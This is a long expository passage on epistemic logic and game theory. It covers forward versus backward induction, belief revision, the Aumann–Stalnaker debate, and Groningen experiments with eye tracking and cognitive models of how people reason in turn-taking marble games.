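In a third state, w3, P makes a mistake. C plays be and knows what P will do, while P plays dg and treats only w1 as possible. P plays d, C plays e, and P gets 1 instead of the 2 that c would have given. C played b by mistake, but P took it as part of a plan. If P were undecided, P would treat both w1 and w3 as possible in either state, without doubting that play is at n2.

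One could get the same effect with the old clauses by enlarging the tree. A fictitious first move selects w1 or w2, and a copy of the game hangs below each branch, so the two copies of n4 can carry different atoms. But the result is a different game. The formula ⟨b⁻⟩root is no longer true at either copy of n2, and P has sixteen strategies instead of four, despite having no new choices.

### Beliefs at nodes that nobody expects play to reach

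Nothing in w1 surprises either player before the last move. But P could instead be certain at the start that C will play ae, as forward induction predicts. If C then plays b, the move contradicts every state that P considered possible. If P only discards the contradicted states, none remain, so P believes everything and satisfies the preconditions of both η¹ and η². The model therefore has to specify in advance what P would believe after b.

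Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, build this into the states. Each state contains a strategy and a type for every player, and the type fixes what the player would believe after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that do not occur in that state. These conditional beliefs are probabilities μ(A | B), the probability of A given B, and they obey the chain rule

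μ(A | C) = μ(A | B) · μ(B | C), whenever A lies within B and B within C.

If P gave b a positive probability at the start, the rule determines P's beliefs at n2 by ordinary conditioning. If P gave b probability zero, the rule reduces to 0 = 0, and P's belief in f after b can have any value. Bonanno's frames can include a similar rule without numbers, in which a player who receives information compatible with their old beliefs keeps the states from those beliefs that fit the information.

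Logicians often use a plausibility order, which ranks the states from most to least plausible. At each node, the player believes whatever is true in the most plausible states that are compatible with the moves so far. If P expects to play g at n4, two orders are enough to distinguish the two solution methods.

| C's strategies, most plausible first | P's belief at the start | P's belief at n2 | P's best move |
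|---|---|---|---|
| ae, be, bf | C will play a | C will play e | c |
| ae, bf, be | C will play a | C will play f | d |

Both versions of P start with the same belief and differ only in how they rank two strategies that both versions think C will not use. A test of P's beliefs at the start of the game could tell them apart only if it included what P would think after b. The thesis *Players' beliefs in extensive form games* gives a formal language for such statements about belief revision, with the soundness and completeness theorems that the 2018 language lacks.

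Forward induction corresponds to a particular policy for revising beliefs. In Battigalli and Siniscalchi's terms, a player strongly believes something if the player is certain of it at the start and stays certain at every node compatible with it. Suppose P strongly believes that C is rational. The move b is compatible with C's rationality, since a rational C could hope for h. P must therefore still be certain at n2 that C is rational, which rules out "b then e" and leaves f.

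Unlike ordinary belief, strong belief in two claims jointly does not imply strong belief in each. Take the claims "C is rational" and "C strongly believes that P is rational". Each is compatible with C playing b, but the two together are not, because a C who expects P to be rational expects g at n4 and therefore expects less from b than the 3 from a. P cannot strongly believe each claim separately, since P would then have to be certain of both at n2. P can strongly believe the two jointly and give up the joint claim when C plays b.

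Extensive-form rationalizability adds a rule for which beliefs a player gives up first. P starts out believing that C is rational and that C believes P is rational. After b, P keeps the first belief and drops the second. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that applying this rule at every level yields exactly the extensive-form rationalizable strategies. They add that the theorem makes the assumptions behind the concept explicit but does not show that players ought to reason this way.

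Their theorem needs a model that contains every conceivable system of conditional beliefs, so the model must be infinite. The forward argument can fail in a small model. If the model leaves out all states in which C hopes for h, every C who plays b is irrational. P's strong belief in C's rationality then has no consequences at n2, so P may expect e and play c. Battigalli and Siniscalchi produce this effect in another game by removing one type of the first player. In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) work out what the same assumptions imply across all models, including small ones. They arrive at a different solution concept, equivalent to a form of rationalizability with restrictions on beliefs. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) points to an operator for "all that a player knows", which might characterize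 extensive-form rationalizability without infinite models.

### Does common knowledge of rationality imply backward induction?

Backward induction also depends on an implicit assumption about belief revision. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant (2010) observe in *Game Solution, Epistemic Dynamics and Fixed-Point Logics* that the values at the leaves are plain payoffs, but those higher up also depend on beliefs about what others will do. P's value of 1 at n3 depends on the prediction that C will play e. Game theorists have long argued over whether rationality alone justifies such predictions.

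In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), the economist Robert Aumann proved that play follows the backward-induction path if substantive rationality is common knowledge at the start. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A player is rational at a node, in Aumann's sense, if the player knows of no other strategy that would yield more from there on. Substantive rationality requires this at all of a player's nodes, even those the player knows the game will not reach. Aumann's proof assumed that no payoffs coincide, but Apt and Simon show that excluding relevant ties is enough.

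In the example, this common knowledge supplies every prediction that backward induction needs, including P's prediction at n2 that C would play e. The example's one tie causes no problem here either.

The usual objection to that prediction is that if C had played b, it would no longer have been common knowledge that C is rational, so P would have had no reason to keep expecting e. The economist Ken Binmore questioned the principle in 1987 and holds that rational players need not use their backward-induction strategies after a deviation. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose work on the question includes *Belief revision in games*, proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction.

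A game with three moves shows how both proofs can be correct. C can stop at once, which gives each player 2. If C goes on, P can stop, which gives each player 1. If P also goes on, C can either stop, which gives each player 0, or go on, which gives each player 3. By backward induction, both players always go on. Now suppose it is common knowledge that C will stop at once, that P would stop at the second node, and that C would go on at the third.

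C is rational, because stopping yields 2 and going on would yield 1. Whether P is rational depends on how we read "P would stop". Aumann judges the plan by what P knows in the actual state. P knows there that C would go on at the third node, so stopping would give P 1 when going on would give 3. P is therefore irrational, and the case does not satisfy the theorem's condition. Stalnaker judges the plan by what P would believe if play came to the second node. C would then have given up 2 to get 1, and P could conclude that C makes mistakes and would make another at the third node. Under that belief, stopping is P's best move, so everyone is rational and knows it, and the game ends at the first node with 2 each.

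Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, confirms this diagnosis with a formal model in which both results are true under suitable assumptions. The results rest on different readings of the claim that a player would be rational on reaching a node. On Aumann's reading, P's view of C's later moves in effect stays fixed, whatever C has done. Strong belief leads to a third view of the same game. When C goes on, P takes this as a sign that C expects to get 3, so P goes on as well, and both players get the backward-induction payoffs, though the argument runs forward.

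Aumann replied that the objection is unsound, and also that it can be avoided in the centipede game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or go on, and each does better by stopping than by going on and having the other stop next. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) assumes only material rationality, which covers the nodes that play reaches. Suppose material rationality is common knowledge. If the last node reached is not the first node of the game, the player who moved just before it knows that play will go no further and would have gained by stopping. The last node reached must therefore be the first, so the first player stops at once. The proof does not depend on what anyone would do at an unreached node.

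Whether a choice counts as rational can depend on when we assess the player's knowledge. Aumann describes a centipede game with three moves in which Bob, who moves second, goes on although Ann will stop at the third move. At the start, Bob also considers possible a state in which Ann stops at the first move but would have gone on at the third, so his choice is rational given what he knows then. Once play reaches his node, he can rule that state out and knows that stopping is better. The theorem requires a choice to be rational given what the player knows when play reaches the node.

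The example game has the same feature, although it is not a centipede game. If P never blunders when play reaches n4, every continuation after b gives C at most 2. If C knows this, C plays a, and this argument does not depend on any claim about unreached nodes. The two camps therefore agree on the outcome here and disagree only about P's plan at n2, where Aumann's condition requires c and Stalnaker's permits d. Aumann concedes that material rationality is not enough in every game. It is not enough in the three-move game above because it applies only to C's first move.

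Later work has narrowed the disagreement to what "knowledge" means. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), by an earlier opponent of Aumann's claim, accepts that the claim can be justified if knowledge is suitably reinterpreted, for instance so that knowing C is rational means continuing to believe it whatever C does. Zvesper (2010), in *Playing with Information*, prefers to speak of beliefs because players can observe each other's moves but not each other's strategies. C's intended move at n3 is part of C's strategy, so P can have at most a belief about it when deciding at n2.

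*A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) shows that, in games where a separate agent acts at each node, the minimal condition for backward induction is that each player knows the players are rational at later nodes. Players need not know this about earlier nodes, so P can meet the condition, think that b was foolish, and still expect e. Aumann's theorem gives P no such guidance after b, because common knowledge of rationality would have led C to play a.

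## Experiments on people: do their choices fit the formulas?

People seldom end a turn-taking game where backward induction would end it. In a 1992 experiment, the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had people play 662 centipede games. According to Ghosh and colleagues, only 37 games (about 6%) ended at the first move, as backward induction predicts. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players suspect each other of pursuing goals other than the official payoffs. For example, a player who thinks the opponent may be an altruist has a reason to go on. Players may also be unable to keep enough of the game tree in working memory to reason back from the end.

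These results show where play stopped, but not what the players believed. In the formula η¹, P plays d at n2 because P believes that C will not play e. To test this on people, an experimenter has to get them to n2 and then find out why they choose c or d.

### A computer that opens with a surprising move

Ghosh and colleagues gave the role of C to a computer and the role of P to 50 students at the University of Groningen who knew little or no game theory. In each game, a marble fell through trapdoors into one of several bins. The participant and the computer each controlled some of the trapdoors, and each bin held a number of marbles for each side. After 14 practice games, every participant played 48 games in eight rounds of six. The experimenters redrew the games in each round so participants would not recognize them. Participants earned 10 euros plus 4 cents per marble.

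According to the instruction sheet, the computer "thinks that you already have a plan", plays the best response to it, and does not learn from earlier games. In each of the four games where the computer moved first, it ended the game at once in two of the eight rounds and played b in the other six, so each participant made six choices at n2 per game.

Game 1 has the same tree and solutions as the example game but somewhat different payoffs. In game 2, C's payoffs after a and e are swapped. In game 3, P gets 4 marbles after either g or h. Game 4 is game 3 with the same swap as in game 2. Games 1′ and 3′ are games 1 and 3 without C's first move, so they start at n2.

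| Game | Backward induction at n2 | Forward induction at n2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | d |
| 2 | c | c |
| 3 | c or d | d |
| 4 | c or d | c or d |
| 1′ | c | c |
| 3′ | c or d | c or d |

The forward-induction hypothesis is that if people reason forward, they should play d more often in game 1 than in games 2 and 1′, and more often in game 3 than in games 4 and 3′.

The instructions made forward induction easier than it would be against a stranger. In game 1, "b then e" is not a best response to any of P's plans, because C gets more by playing a. A participant who trusted the instruction sheet and worked out what it implied could therefore be certain after b that the computer would play f. Such a participant had the belief that η¹ requires and should have played d every time.

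### The result, and an explanation from attitudes to risk

Participants as a group did play d more often in game 1 than in game 2, and more often in game 3 than in game 4. The comparisons with the shortened games went against the hypothesis. Only two of the 50 participants played d much more often in game 1 than in game 1′, and four slightly more often, while 24 played d more often in game 1′. Two participants played d much more often in game 3 than in game 3′, ten slightly more often, and 17 less often.

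These comparisons may be somewhat biased against forward induction. Participants made eight choices in each shortened game but only six at n2 in each full game, and the paper does not state whether it compared numbers or proportions. If it compared numbers, someone who always played d would count as playing it more in game 1′ (eight times) than in game 1 (six times). Even so, few participants showed a clear difference in the predicted direction.

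Ghosh and colleagues also found another explanation for the difference between games 3 and 4. Suppose P ignores the move b and considers only what C will do at n3. If C continues, C gets 1 or 4 marbles, an average of 2.5 at even odds, depending on a last move that makes no difference to P. Playing e gives C a certain 2 marbles in game 3 and 3 in game 4, so continuing looks better in game 3 and stopping looks better in game 4. If P reasons this way, P plays d in game 3 and c in game 4 without considering what C gave up at n1.

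A similar argument applies to games 1 and 2, where C should be more inclined to stop for a sure payoff of 3 than for a sure payoff of 2. Several participants described such reasoning. One thought that the computer took the option with the highest expected value, and worked out the figure of 2.5. Only one participant's answer suggested forward induction. This student had noticed that the computer sometimes did not expect him or her to maximize, and took a risk when that happened.

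The swap between a and e was meant to change only what C had given up, but it also changed what C could still get. Ghosh and colleagues therefore judged that the experiment gave no conclusive evidence of forward induction.

### What a choice at n2 reveals

P's own payoffs also matter, because they determine how confident P has to be in f before d is worth the risk. In the example game, the threshold is one third. If P gives f a probability of p and will play g at n4, the expected payoff from d is 4p + (1 − p), which is more than the 2 from c when p > 1/3.

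In general, the threshold is (u(c) − u(e)) / (u(g) − u(e)), where u(x) is P's payoff after x. In the next table, the payoffs for the first experiment come partly from the comparisons in the formulas of *Studying strategies and types of players* (Ghosh and Verbrugge, 2018), the paper with the belief language.

| Games | P's payoff after c | After d, e | After d, f, g | P should play d if p exceeds |
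|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example game | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1/3 |
| First experiment: 1, 2, 1′ | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2/3 |
| First experiment: 3, 4, 3′ | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |

P's choice of d in the example game thus shows at most that P thinks the probability of f is above one third. The formula η¹ requires P to believe outright that C will not play e. If P considers e and f equally likely, P lacks that belief and the precondition of η¹ is false, but d is still P's best move. An observer who sees only d cannot tell whether P is certain of f or considers e and f equally likely.

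The thresholds also assume that P cares only about the average number of marbles. If P dislikes risk, the threshold rises. In the example game, it is about 0.41 if P values n marbles at the square root of n, and exactly 1/2 if P values them at the logarithm of n. A P who gives f a probability of 0.45 would play d in the first case and c in the second, so we can't infer both P's beliefs and P's attitude to risk from a single choice.

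An experimenter could make d more informative by raising the payoff after c. If P received 39 after c, 10 after e, 40 after g and 30 after h, both solution methods would prescribe the same moves as before, but d would have a higher expected payoff than c only if P gave f a probability above 29/30. Choosing d would then be good evidence that P was nearly certain of f, at least if P does not enjoy gambling.

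In some rounds, after choosing at n2, participants also reported whether they had thought that the computer would most likely play e, would most likely play f, or neither. These answers are closer to what η¹ describes than the choices alone, but thinking a move "most likely" is weaker than full belief. Ghosh and colleagues used only the choices in their first analysis.

### A second experiment with the same continuation

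Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, removed the flaw in the payoffs. The new games 1 and 2 differ only in C's payoff after a. From n2 on, both are identical to game 1′. Games 3 and 4 are related to game 3′ in the same way. If P plays differently in games 1 and 2, the difference can no longer come from C's payoff after e.

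They also chose the amounts so that simple averages would give little guidance. At n3, C can take 3 for certain or continue and get 1 or 6, which averages 3.5 at even odds, so a mildly cautious C could choose either. P's payoffs after c, e and g are the same as in the example game, so the threshold for d is again 1/3. Each participant received 3.75 euros per marble for one randomly drawn game, which gave them more reason to care about a single marble.

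As forward induction predicts, the 50 students chose c more often in game 2 than in game 1, and more often in game 4 than in game 3. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01 and p < 0.02). But few individuals showed the pattern: 14 played c at least two times more in game 2 than in game 1, five did the opposite, and the other 31 showed little difference. Between games 3 and 4, ten showed the predicted difference and 40 showed little.

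Neither method explains what participants did in game 1′. Both prescribe c, but only 13 of the 50 participants played c in more than half of their rounds. Their choices fit better with a much simpler kind of reasoning, in which a player thinks that the opponent moves at random. Economists who study how many steps people reason ahead often start from such a player. This player expects 2.5 marbles from d and 2 from c, and so plays d in all six games.

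The difference between games 1 and 2 might also come from experience. The computer always played e at n3 in game 2, so d earned the participant 1 marble every time. In game 1, b could only be part of the plan "b then f", so d followed by g always earned 4. A participant who learned to tell the games apart, despite the changing pictures, could have learned to prefer d in game 1 without thinking about why the computer had played b. This effect would not be present in the first-round choices.

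When participants had a choice at n2 in game 1, they chose d about 60% of the time. The computer always went on to f, so every d led to n4, which participants reached in 181 of these 300 games.

At n4, participants chose h only twice. The part of η¹ in which P expects to play g therefore fits their choices well, although the formula describes P's belief at n2, not P's later move. In games 3 and 4, where h does not reduce P's payoff and gives C 6 marbles instead of 1, participants chose h 40% of the time. One said that "even against the computer it felt wrong" to take the other option.

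Ghosh and colleagues also looked for groups of players with latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups whose members tend to make similar choices. They used games 3 and 4 and found three groups:

- An estimated 46% continued with d and then chose g.
- Another 34% continued with d and then chose h.
- The remaining 20% tended to choose c, and g if they reached n4.

Participants' explanations matched these groups fairly well. In the two groups that continued, 37 of the 41 people had described themselves as willing to take a risk. Seven of the nine people in the group that stopped had given cautious reasons, and 15 of the 19 in the group that chose h had given cooperative ones. Many participants saw the computer's first move as an attempt to win more, or possibly as an offer to cooperate, so they didn't think it needed explaining.

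Under these explanations, P's goals differ from those in the formulas. If P values C's winnings, the marbles no longer measure how good an outcome is for P, so the payoff atoms in a strategy formula describe the wrong quantity.

### Two ways of sorting the players

Ghosh and Verbrugge used the first experiment's data again, sorting the participants by two typologies that Halder, Sharma and colleagues (2015) had introduced in *How do adults reason about their opponent?*. That paper's abstract describes the tests of these typologies as exploratory.

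One typology comes from a latent class analysis of the choices at n2. Each participant made 24 of these choices, six in each of games 1 to 4. Fitting two groups with a separate probability for each of the 24 choices would have meant estimating 49 numbers, too many for 50 participants, so Ghosh and Verbrugge divided the choices into an early half and a late half and looked for two groups in each. In both halves, they found one group that behaved roughly as they expected from forward induction and another that behaved more randomly.

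They called the 24 participants who were in the first group in both halves "expected" players, and the nine who moved into it in the late half "learners". The 17 "random" players were the ten who were never in it and the seven who left it, so nearly as many participants moved away from the expected pattern as toward it.

The name "expected" is misleading for game 1. The next table shows which move the 24 expected players chose more often in each game.

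| Game | Backward induction | Forward induction | Expected players' more frequent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | d | c |
| 2 | c | c | c |
| 3 | c or d | d | d |
| 4 | c or d | c or d | d |

Their more frequent moves are compatible with backward induction in all four games and with forward induction in only three. The differences between games do resemble forward induction, since these players chose d more often in game 1 than in game 2 and more often in game 3 than in game 4. But the more frequent moves may have a simpler explanation. By the thresholds given earlier, a player who always gives f a probability of 0.6 would play c in games 1 and 2, where d requires more than 2/3, and d in games 3 and 4, where it requires more than 1/2.

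Ghosh and Verbrugge also wrote formulas for these types that include points in time. For game 1, with two points in time, their expected player chooses d both times, a learner chooses c and then d, and a random player chooses d and then c. For the experiment, they suggested describing expected players as those who play d in the last five of the six rounds. That description can't be right for game 1, where the expected players as a group chose c more often than d.

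Average earnings differed only slightly between the types. Expected players earned 14.64 euros, learners 14.46 and random players 14.42. At 4 cents per marble, the gap between the highest and lowest average is five and a half marbles over 48 games. Expected players also took longer to choose than random players.

The other typology is based on how participants, when asked at the end of the experiment, said they thought the computer would move. Ghosh and Verbrugge classified an answer as zero-order if it mentioned only behaviour, as first-order if it attributed a mental state such as planning or expecting to the computer, and as second-order if that mental state was about the participant's own mental state. They found 5 zero-order, 27 first-order and 16 second-order players. Two participants said they did not know.

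Such an answer shows how a participant described the computer afterwards, which may not be how the participant reasoned during play. The instructions also stated that the computer thinks the participant has a plan, so a participant who merely repeated this would count as second-order. Average earnings rose slightly with the order, from 14.46 to 14.51 to 14.58 euros, a total difference of three marbles.

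If both typologies measured how well people reason, second-order players should be mostly expected players. They were not.

| | No answer | Zero-order | First-order | Second-order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 24 |
| Learner | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Random | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 17 |

Among participants with a classifiable answer, 7 of 16 random players and 8 of 23 expected players gave a second-order answer. Only the learners clearly matched, with 7 of 9 giving first-order answers, but that group is very small.

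Ghosh and Verbrugge found that the expected and random players who gave second-order answers differed in what they wrote. Four of the eight expected players mentioned aversion to risk, compared with one of the seven random players. Three of the random players instead wrote about whether the opponent was competitive or trusting. Participants' choices may therefore have been affected more by what they attributed to the computer than by the depth of their reasoning about it.

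### Formulas for the three orders

Ghosh and Verbrugge express the orders of theory of mind as formulas for P at n2. With the abbreviations used earlier, where φ describes the payoffs and at2 is true only at n2, they are:

τ⁰ = [φ ∧ ψ_P ∧ at2 ↦ c]

τ¹ = [φ ∧ ψ_P ∧ ψ_C ∧ at2 ∧ B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩¬e ↦ d]

τ² = [φ ∧ ψ_P ∧ ψ_C ∧ at2 ∧ B(P,n2)⟨d⁺⟩¬e ∧ B(P,n2)B(C,n3)⟨f⁺⟩h ↦ d]

The number of nested belief operators increases from zero to two, as intended. The moves are harder to justify. Ghosh and Verbrugge also describe each order in words, and we can apply these descriptions to the example game.

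A zero-order player stops only if stopping gives a higher payoff than any still possible later. At n2, c gives P 2 and the highest later payoff is 4, so a zero-order P would continue with d, but τ⁰ prescribes c. The same mismatch arises in game 1 of the first experiment, where P compares 2 with 3. The move c would fit a more short-sighted player, who compares c only with the next possible ending, after e.

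A first-order player may assume that C follows this simple rule. At n3, C compares 2 from stopping with a possible 4 from continuing, and continues with f. P knows that g will then be available and so plays d, as τ¹ prescribes. When Ghosh and Verbrugge explain τ¹ in words, they have P play c, evidently by mistake, since both the formula and the description of the type lead to d.

A second-order player expects C to think that P will follow the simple rule at n4. That rule selects g, which gives P 4 marbles instead of 3. If C expects g, C plays e for 2 marbles rather than f for 1, so P should play c at n2. Under the formula τ², C expects h instead, and P should play d.

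| Order | Move from the description in words | Move in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | d | c |
| First | d | d |
| Second | c | d |

The descriptions and formulas agree only for the first order. With either set of moves, two of the three orders lead to the same choice at n2, so choices in this game could not distinguish all three orders even if the formulas were corrected.

### The figures of 84% and 97%

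After stating η¹, Ghosh and Verbrugge report that about 84% of the players in games 1 and 2 of the experiment behaved similarly to what it describes, as did 97% in games 3 and 4. Later they state that more than 84% of participants made decisions according to η¹. They do not explain how they calculated these percentages.

The 84% figure very probably comes from the first analysis of the experiment, in which 42 of the 50 participants played d at least as often in game 1 as in game 2. Because ties count, the 84% includes anyone who played c in every round of both games, although η¹ prescribes d, and anyone who always played d, whatever they believed. The count compares choices between two games, while η¹ links a belief to a choice in one game with fixed payoffs.

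The corresponding count for games 3 and 4 is 47 of 50, or 94%. The figure of 97% cannot be a share of 50 participants, since 48 would be 96% and 49 would be 98%. It may be a misprint or come from a different calculation.

It would also be hard to explain why the 24 expected players, the group closest to the authors' predictions, chose c more often in game 1 if 84% of participants had mostly played d there. Players who lacked the belief in η¹ satisfy the formula automatically, but they did not reason the way it describes.

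A better comparison would use the answers about the computer's next move and count, for each answer in game 1, how often the participant had played d. If people follow η¹ and also play c when they lack the belief it specifies, those who answered f should often have played d, and those who answered e or "neither" should rarely have done so. If people weigh probabilities, those who answered "neither" should often have played d in the second experiment, where the threshold is 1/3, but rarely in the first, where it is 2/3.

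## Eye movements, response times and simulated players

Comparing players' answers with their choices would still not show how they reached either, because different rules can lead to the same move. At n2 in the example game, a player who uses backward induction plays c. So does a short-sighted player who compares only the 2 that P gets from c with the 1 from the next possible ending. A player who believes that C will play f chooses d, and so does one who wants the 4 after g and ignores C. Ghosh and colleagues consider choices too crude a measure of the steps of reasoning. Researchers in Groningen therefore also recorded where players looked and how long they took. They then turned strategy formulas into simulated players with their own response times.

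### Where players look

In *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind*, Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues (2012) tracked the eye movements of 23 psychology students playing a simpler marble game. It had the same structure as the example game from n2 on. The participant chose whether to stop or continue, then the computer did, and then the participant made the last choice. The four bins held marbles in different shades, and each player wanted the darkest marble of their own colour. The screen showed no numbers, so participants could not calculate averages. They knew that the computer played rationally and took their last move into account.

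After 20 training games, each participant made the first move in 64 test games. The researchers chose payoffs for which first-order and second-order reasoning lead to opposite first moves. Participants chose correctly about 90% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues give 94% for this type of game, citing an earlier experiment, and about 60–70% for equivalent games in other researchers' experiments.

Such a high score suggests backward induction, the method that reliably finds the right move. But backward induction also predicts the order in which a player looks at the payoffs. With the example's payoffs, P would first compare P's payoffs after g and h, then C's payoffs after e and g, and finally P's payoffs after c and e. Each comparison can begin with either payoff, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences.

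The alternative is forward reasoning with backtracking, in which the player starts at the first decision and moves on as long as something better seems to lie ahead. In the example, P sees 2 after c, notices the 4 after g, and checks whether C would let play get that far. C would not, since C prefers 2 after e to 1 after g, so P goes back, compares c with e, and plays c. Despite the similar name, this is unrelated to forward induction, since it concerns only the order in which a player inspects the tree.

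To compare the two methods, Meijering and colleagues counted the looks they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn an observed sequence into a predicted one. They took the closest of the eight predictions for each method and divided the count by the length of the longer sequence. For example, if an observed sequence of seven looks matches a prediction except for one extra look, the distance is 1/7. In the last block of games, the observed sequences were significantly closer to forward reasoning with backtracking than to backward induction (t(22) = 5.64, p < 0.001).

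Dividing by length does not make this comparison entirely fair. If an observed sequence has L looks and a prediction has only m, at least L − m looks must be removed, so the distance cannot fall below 1 − m/L. For an observed sequence of 20 looks, the minimum is 0.7 for a prediction of six looks and 0.4 for one of twelve. The forward predictions are longer, because their backtracking part alone resembles a complete backward sequence, so they had an advantage with participants who looked around a lot. However, they also came closer to the observed sequences than randomly shuffled versions of those sequences did. Length cannot explain that, because shuffling does not change it.

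The timing of the looks gives separate support. Meijering and colleagues broke the sequences into 6,126 overlapping runs of three looks. Of the ten most common runs, five went backward (24.5% of all runs) and five went forward (22.5%). The forward runs were concentrated in the first two seconds of a game, while the backward runs were spread over about five seconds. Participants thus tended to go through the tree forward first and then in both directions. Some backward runs came early, which suggests that participants used backward induction in some games.

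Ghosh and colleagues also compare games in which the participant should stop at once with games in which the participant should continue. A player who uses pure backward induction begins at the last two bins in both kinds of game, so the first looks should be alike, but they differed.

### What gaze can show about beliefs

The marble travelled from left to right, so forward reasoning followed the normal reading direction. Participants might just have been reading the payoffs before they started to reason. Meijering and colleagues reply that participants also kept looking at the trapdoors, which were the same in every game, so there was nothing new to read there. They accept that the display and the falling marble may have encouraged forward reasoning, so the same people might look at a differently drawn tree in another order.

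Gaze also does not reliably show what a player believes. A P who expects e and a P who expects f can look at the same payoffs in the same order and draw different conclusions about C. It is more informative when a player does not look at something, because a P who never looks at C's payoffs has not derived a belief about C from them in that game, even if P later claims otherwise. *Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect* reports a related pattern, in which attention to one's own strategies rises at a low level of sophistication and attention to the opponent's strategies rises only at a much higher level.

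A model that fits players' choices may not fit their eye movements, so neither kind of data can replace the other. The review *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* describes an experiment on learning in games in which models of adaptive learning fitted the choices best, while models in which players reason a limited number of steps ahead fitted the eye movements best.

Verbrugge, Meijering and colleagues (2018), in *Stepwise training supports strategic second-order theory of mind in turn-taking games*, note that adults sometimes make decisions that do not fit what they predict the other player will do. Polonio and Coricelli (2018), in *Testing the level of consistency between choices and beliefs in games*, had people choose in simple games and state what they expected their counterparts to do, and used gaze to look for the causes of such mismatches. These mismatches matter for η¹, in which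 the belief leads directly to the move. A player who believes that C will not play e, but plays c out of caution or confusion, violates the formula even though the part about belief describes the player correctly.

### From a formula to a simulated player

Top, Verbrugge and Ghosh (2018) point out in *An automated method for building cognitive models for turn-based games* that researchers cannot derive response times or eye movements from the strategy logic alone. To predict response times, they need a theory of which mental steps a player goes through and how long each one takes.

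They take this theory from a cognitive architecture, a general program for simulating human thought. ACT-R, one of the most widely used, has separate modules for vision, movement and memory, and each passes on information through a buffer that holds only one item. Each item in long-term memory has an activation value, which rises with use and falls over time. The higher this value, the faster and more reliably the model retrieves the item. Another buffer, the problem state, holds intermediate results, and storing something in it typically takes 200 milliseconds. Rules of the form "if the buffers contain this, do that" control the whole process.

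PRIMs, which Niels Taatgen introduced in 2013, builds on ACT-R but splits its rules into small steps that move, copy or compare single pieces of information. With practice, the program combines steps that often occur together. Ghosh and her co-authors had planned to build their first simulated players in ACT-R. Ghosh and Verbrugge switched to PRIMs for the language with the belief operator because they wanted to model more sophisticated reasoning, including beliefs about the opponent's beliefs.

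Their procedure turns a formula such as η¹ into the following steps:

1. The model finds a payoff on the screen, directs its attention there and stores the number in the problem state. It repeats this for each payoff in the formula.
2. It compares the payoffs as the formula requires and stores the results.
3. For a belief operator, it attends to the node that the operator names and stores the expected move as a belief.
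4. For a belief about a belief, it creates a memory item for the outer belief with a link to an item for the inner one.
5. It retrieves the stored beliefs. If the available moves are c and d and the belief is that C will play f, a rule makes the model press the key for d.

Since each buffer holds only one item, the model must repeatedly move payoffs between the problem state and long-term memory, and each transfer takes time. Players with longer preconditions are therefore usually slower. The procedure stores the belief given in the formula rather than deriving it from C's payoffs, so the simulated player has a belief about C without a reason for it, as in η¹.

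### Two players and their response times

Ghosh and Verbrugge ran this kind of simulation for two simple players in games 1′ and 3′ of the first experiment, the shortened games in which P moves first. The short-sighted player compares the payoff for stopping with the payoff at the next possible ending. The own-payoff player looks at all of P's payoffs and heads for the highest, ignoring what C wants. Their formulas are:

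- κ for game 1′ = [δ ∧ γ ∧ (0 ≤ 2) ∧ root ↦ c]
- κ for game 3′ = [δ ∧ γ ∧ (2 ≤ 3) ∧ root ↦ c]
- χ for game 1′ = [α ∧ β ∧ δ ∧ γ ∧ (0 ≤ 2) ∧ (2 ≤ 3) ∧ (1 ≤ 2) ∧ root ↦ d]
- χ for game 3′ = [α ∧ β ∧ δ ∧ γ ∧ (2 ≤ 3) ∧ (3 ≤ 4) ∧ root ↦ d]

Parts α to δ describe the endings as before, with the relevant game's payoffs. χ now stands for a whole rule, unrelated to the part of η¹ that describes what C gave up.

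Each model ran as 50 virtual participants, who played 50 rounds of each game. The next table compares the average time they took to make their first decision with the times of the human participants whose choices fitted the own-payoff rule.

| | Game 1′ | Game 3′ |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted model (κ) | about 4,000 ms | about 4,000 ms |
| Own-payoff model (χ) | over 8,000 ms | about 7,500 ms |
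| Human participants | over 8,000 ms | about 7,500 ms |

The own-payoff model closely matches the human response times and, like the participants, is slower in game 1′ than in game 3′. The formulas suggest that this is because game 1′ requires more comparisons. Its formula contains three, while two are enough to find the highest payoff in game 3′ because P gets 4 after both g and h. The short-sighted model makes one comparison in each game and takes about the same time in both.

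This comparison is a weak test of how people reason. The human times in the table are for choices of d, which already ruled out the short-sighted rule because it prescribes c. Response times would be more useful for explaining choices of c, which fit both the short-sighted rule and backward induction. Ghosh and Verbrugge did not compare the human times with a model of backward induction or of η¹. Neither κ nor χ contains a belief operator, so the close match provides no evidence about the new part of the language.

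Backward induction, like the own-payoff rule, could explain the difference between the games. A player who uses backward induction also compares g with h, and could save time when they are equal. Top and colleagues later wrote a model of backward induction by hand, and it was slightly faster in games with such a tie.

They also mention a more serious problem, which is that the simulated players of Ghosh and Verbrugge did not move their gaze, although the published procedure includes finding and attending to each payoff. When Top and colleagues added eye movements, their own models became much slower than people. The earlier match in absolute times may therefore have depended on leaving out eye movements, which every human participant had to make.

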